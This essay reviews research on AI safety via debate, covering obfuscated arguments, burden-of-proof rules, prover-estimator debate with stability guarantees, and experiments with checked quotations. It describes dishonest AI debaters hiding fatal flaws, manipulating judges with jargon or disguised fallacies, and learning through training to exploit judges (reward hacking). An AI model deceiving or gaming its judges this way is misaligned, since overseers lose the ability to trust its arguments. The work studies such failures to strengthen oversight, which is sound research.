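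In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater, one defending the wrong answer, could often build an obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a fatal error that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a number X and argue that none are below X and none are above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range into smaller ones, a judge who checks one of the small ranges will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

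Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest argument looks so different. They had more difficulty with physics questions, such as one about icebergs. In these debates, a debater could support a wrong answer with a plausible subclaim that had about an even chance of being true, then support that subclaim in the same way, and so on. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so questioning may not expose the false ones.

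### Refusing credit for what nobody can check

The strict rule would count only checked steps, so a debater would gain nothing by hiding a flaw in an argument too long to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar rule for a person consulting a single AI. The person decides whether to accept a claim based only on the checks it has passed, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim.

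The objection is that a true answer may also need a long argument. Experts often reach an answer quickly using concepts and instincts they developed over years, which they have to replace with explicit steps to convince a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could establish this way. When they tried to write out honest arguments for their physics questions, two reached about 30 claims each before they were half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the right answer.

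*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI can become too long to write out if every step must be simple enough for a person to judge.

A judge who samples a few steps can't easily tell the two kinds of argument apart, because in both, one debater insists the argument is sound, the other insists it contains an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Courts face a similar problem with evidence like that on butadiene, which was sound before human studies confirmed it.

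### A 50-step truth and a 10-step falsehood

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the argument for the true answer has 50 steps and the argument for the false one has 10. The judge checks every step and credits an argument only if all its steps pass. Each step passes with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A correct step sometimes fails because the judge misunderstands it or can't find the evidence. The flawed step in the false argument passes as often as a correct one because the dishonest debater has hidden the flaw well.

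Chance that the true argument survives = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Chance that the false argument survives = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The judge treats every step alike, but the true argument fails almost two-thirds of the time and the false one less than a fifth of the time. For the true argument to do as well as the false one, each of its steps would have to survive with probability 0.996.

The false argument is the only survivor in 52% of debates, and the true argument in 7%. In the other 41%, either both survive or neither does, so the result depends on what the judge does next:

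| If both arguments survive, or neither does, the judge | Honest debater wins | Dishonest debater wins | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules against the honest debater, who bears the burden of proof | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| tosses a coin | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| rules against the dishonest debater, who bears the burden of proof | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| declines to decide | 7% | 52% | 41% |

The honest debater's win rate is 41 percentage points higher when the other side bears the burden of proof than when it bears the burden itself, but even then it loses slightly more often than it wins. A judge who decided by coin toss would do better than the judge does in any of these cases.

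Designers don't know which debater is dishonest, so they have to assign the burden by something they can see, such as which answer would be more dangerous to accept by mistake. If the question is whether a program is safe to run, they could put the burden on the debater who says yes. The judge would then approve fewer unsafe programs, but would also reject safe ones whose safety takes a long argument to establish.

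A civil court has to rule for one side. If a plaintiff can't prove that a drug caused an injury, the defendant wins, but the court doesn't have to conclude that the drug is harmless. The difference between failing to prove a claim and disproving it matters in AI training, because a judge who treats "nobody has shown that this program is safe" as "this program is unsafe" will reward a debater for saying the program is unsafe, which may be false.

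Abstaining avoids that mistake in the 41% of debates that the check doesn't settle. It doesn't help in the rest, and the honest debater wins only about one in nine of those. AI judges may also be reluctant to abstain. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that they under-use verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow such verdicts.

All of these results depend on the false argument being the shorter one. If the lengths were swapped, the honest debater would win 52% of debates when it bore the burden of proof and 93% when its opponent did. The rule favours whichever debater can argue in fewer steps. But in court, excluding both sides' experts equally hurts plaintiffs mainly because they need an expert and defendants often don't.

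The quality of the checks also matters. If the judge caught the flawed step half the time, the false argument would survive in only 42% of debates, not far above the 36% for the true argument.

### Arguments that can lose a step

The honest debater does badly in the example because a single failed step ruins the argument. If it instead offered 50 pieces of evidence, each with the same 0.98 chance of surviving, and its conclusion needed any 45 of them, the argument would survive more than 99.9% of the time.

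Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this kind of robustness in a protocol called prover-estimator debate. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the two continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

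The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and gains more when the errors are bigger. The prover therefore has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities, whereas in the original form of debate the opponent had to find the flaw in the argument.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw.

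The drawback is that a dishonest estimator can attack a sound argument in the same way, by casting a little doubt on many subclaims at once. An honest prover is sure to overcome this only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the debaters agree to follow the majority. To reverse the conclusion, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all 50 of its steps has ρ = 50, so a 1% chance of error in each step could give its conclusion a 50% chance of being wrong.

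Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a different guarantee for each side. An honest prover comes out ahead against any estimator if it has a stable argument made of subclaims it can answer. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, whether or not the argument is stable, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. The protocol therefore puts the burden of proof on the prover, and a true answer loses if the prover can support it only with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

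The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof. Even with the correction, the estimator's guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular question wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee to cover each question individually and makes the strict rule explicit. If the second debater shows that the first debater's argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims, the first debater loses immediately, even if the answer is true. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues from there.

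Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and a majority would be enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be wrong, so checking 11 at random will find an error more than 95% of the time. If the debater claims only 50 supporting papers, a single wrong claim would reverse the result, so the judge would have to check all 50 to be sure.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of checks for any protocol that gets information about human judgment only by asking people questions. Their own protocol roughly matches this limit, so better debating rules of the same kind would not greatly reduce the number of checks that sensitive arguments need.

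Some true answers need an argument in which every step holds, as in a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit these arguments to a computer proof checker and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A proof checker doesn't reject valid steps, so a long proof would no longer be at a disadvantage.

For the remaining claims, it matters whether the judge applies the rule to each piece of evidence or to the whole argument. An AI judge that assessed each piece separately and gave no credit to the doubtful ones would make the mistake that Melnick criticised in courts. It would also reject arguments that are stable because they don't depend on any one piece.

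### Experiments with checked quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a simple check on quotations. Two AI debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who couldn't read the story. A program marked each quotation as verified only if its words matched the text, and the researchers told AI judges to trust only verified quotations.

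| Judge | No help | One AI arguing for an assigned answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

These figures show that debate helped, but not how much of the improvement came from checking quotations. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and much more accurate when debaters could only quote, than when debaters could do both. Free argument helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one, which supports the strict rule.

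However, the task suited that rule. The researchers chose questions with clear answers, and a few lines from the story were often enough to support the right answer, so the honest argument was short. The test also changed both what the debaters could say and what the judge could credit. Some AI judges believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, so removing a claim may be more effective than telling a judge to ignore it.

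No 2026 experiment seems to have run the same debates with and without a rule against crediting unchecked claims. The closest is probably *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which compared several procedures using the same evidence on 300 real-world claims. In the strictest procedure, two AI roles proposed quotations for and against each claim, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. An AI auditor then judged what each quotation established, without seeing the proposer's interpretation. The program reached a verdict only from findings that passed both checks, and otherwise abstained.

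| Procedure | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small AI judge | 186 |
| Strict procedure alone | 153 to 164 |
| Strict verdict where there is one, otherwise the judge's | 195 |
| Majority of five verdicts from the same judge | 196 |

The strict procedure did worse than the judge alone because it abstained on almost half the claims. When it reached a verdict, it was right about four times in five. It improved results only when the judge's ordinary verdict replaced its abstentions, and asking the same judge five times worked just as well with similar resources. The results therefore depended on what was done when nothing passed the checks, as in the 50-step example.

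Other experiments suggest that checking mainly reduces how often judges accept wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, added an AI critic to help a weaker AI judge assess solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, possibly because the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them, or because the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

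In *VeRA* (2026), an AI judge working alone accepted about 25 of 137 wrong answers and rejected about 28 of 58 right ones. Debate reduced these errors to 3 and 21, with up to 25 times as many calls to the models. The debate system still rejected more than a third of the right answers, some of them because the solutions were hard to check. The objection to the strict rule predicts such rejections, although the experiment didn't test the rule itself.

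Debaters can also mislead in ways that checks on facts don't catch. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories, in which both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. When one debater used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or a disguised fallacy, verdicts shifted towards that debater by 8.6 percentage points. This probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

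*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse how a debater can win with accurate claims and still choose among them to serve a hidden aim.

### What carries over from the courts

In AI debates too, the share of claims a judge rejects is weak evidence of whether the judge is right. But researchers who know the right answers can count wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted claims, as *VeRA* does. They can also see every debate, because AI debates don't settle before a ruling unless the designers allow it.

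Designers can also assign the sides at random, which nobody can do with plaintiffs and defendants. Khan and colleagues had each debater argue both answers, so that a more skilful debater would not always be on the same side. Switching sides does not remove differences between the answers, though, so if true answers need longer arguments, whoever defends them will still be at a disadvantage.

As in the courts, a lot may depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one comparison in which debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance.

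Debaters will probably adapt to stricter screening much more than lawyers did after Daubert. Lawyers could only choose and prepare their experts more carefully, whereas training changes the debater itself over a very large number of debates and rewards whatever gets past the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In the 50-step example, a dishonest debater might learn to hide flaws that survive even more than 98% of checks, and an honest one might learn to give shorter or more stable arguments. Tests on untrained debaters can't show which would improve faster.

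Researchers could test this directly by training debaters separately with and without the strict rule, then comparing them on questions with known answers. They could assign the sides and the burden of proof at random, and group the questions by how many steps the shortest known argument for the right answer takes. About 300 debates under each rule would usually be enough to detect a change in accuracy from 70% to 80%. But the debates should come from several training runs, because 300 debates between one trained pair mostly show how that pair behaves, just as thousands of Connecticut cases reflected a single change in the law.

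Using questions with known answers would still limit the result. People usually know an answer because somebody has managed to check it, so these questions probably involve too few of the long arguments that the strict rule would hurt most.
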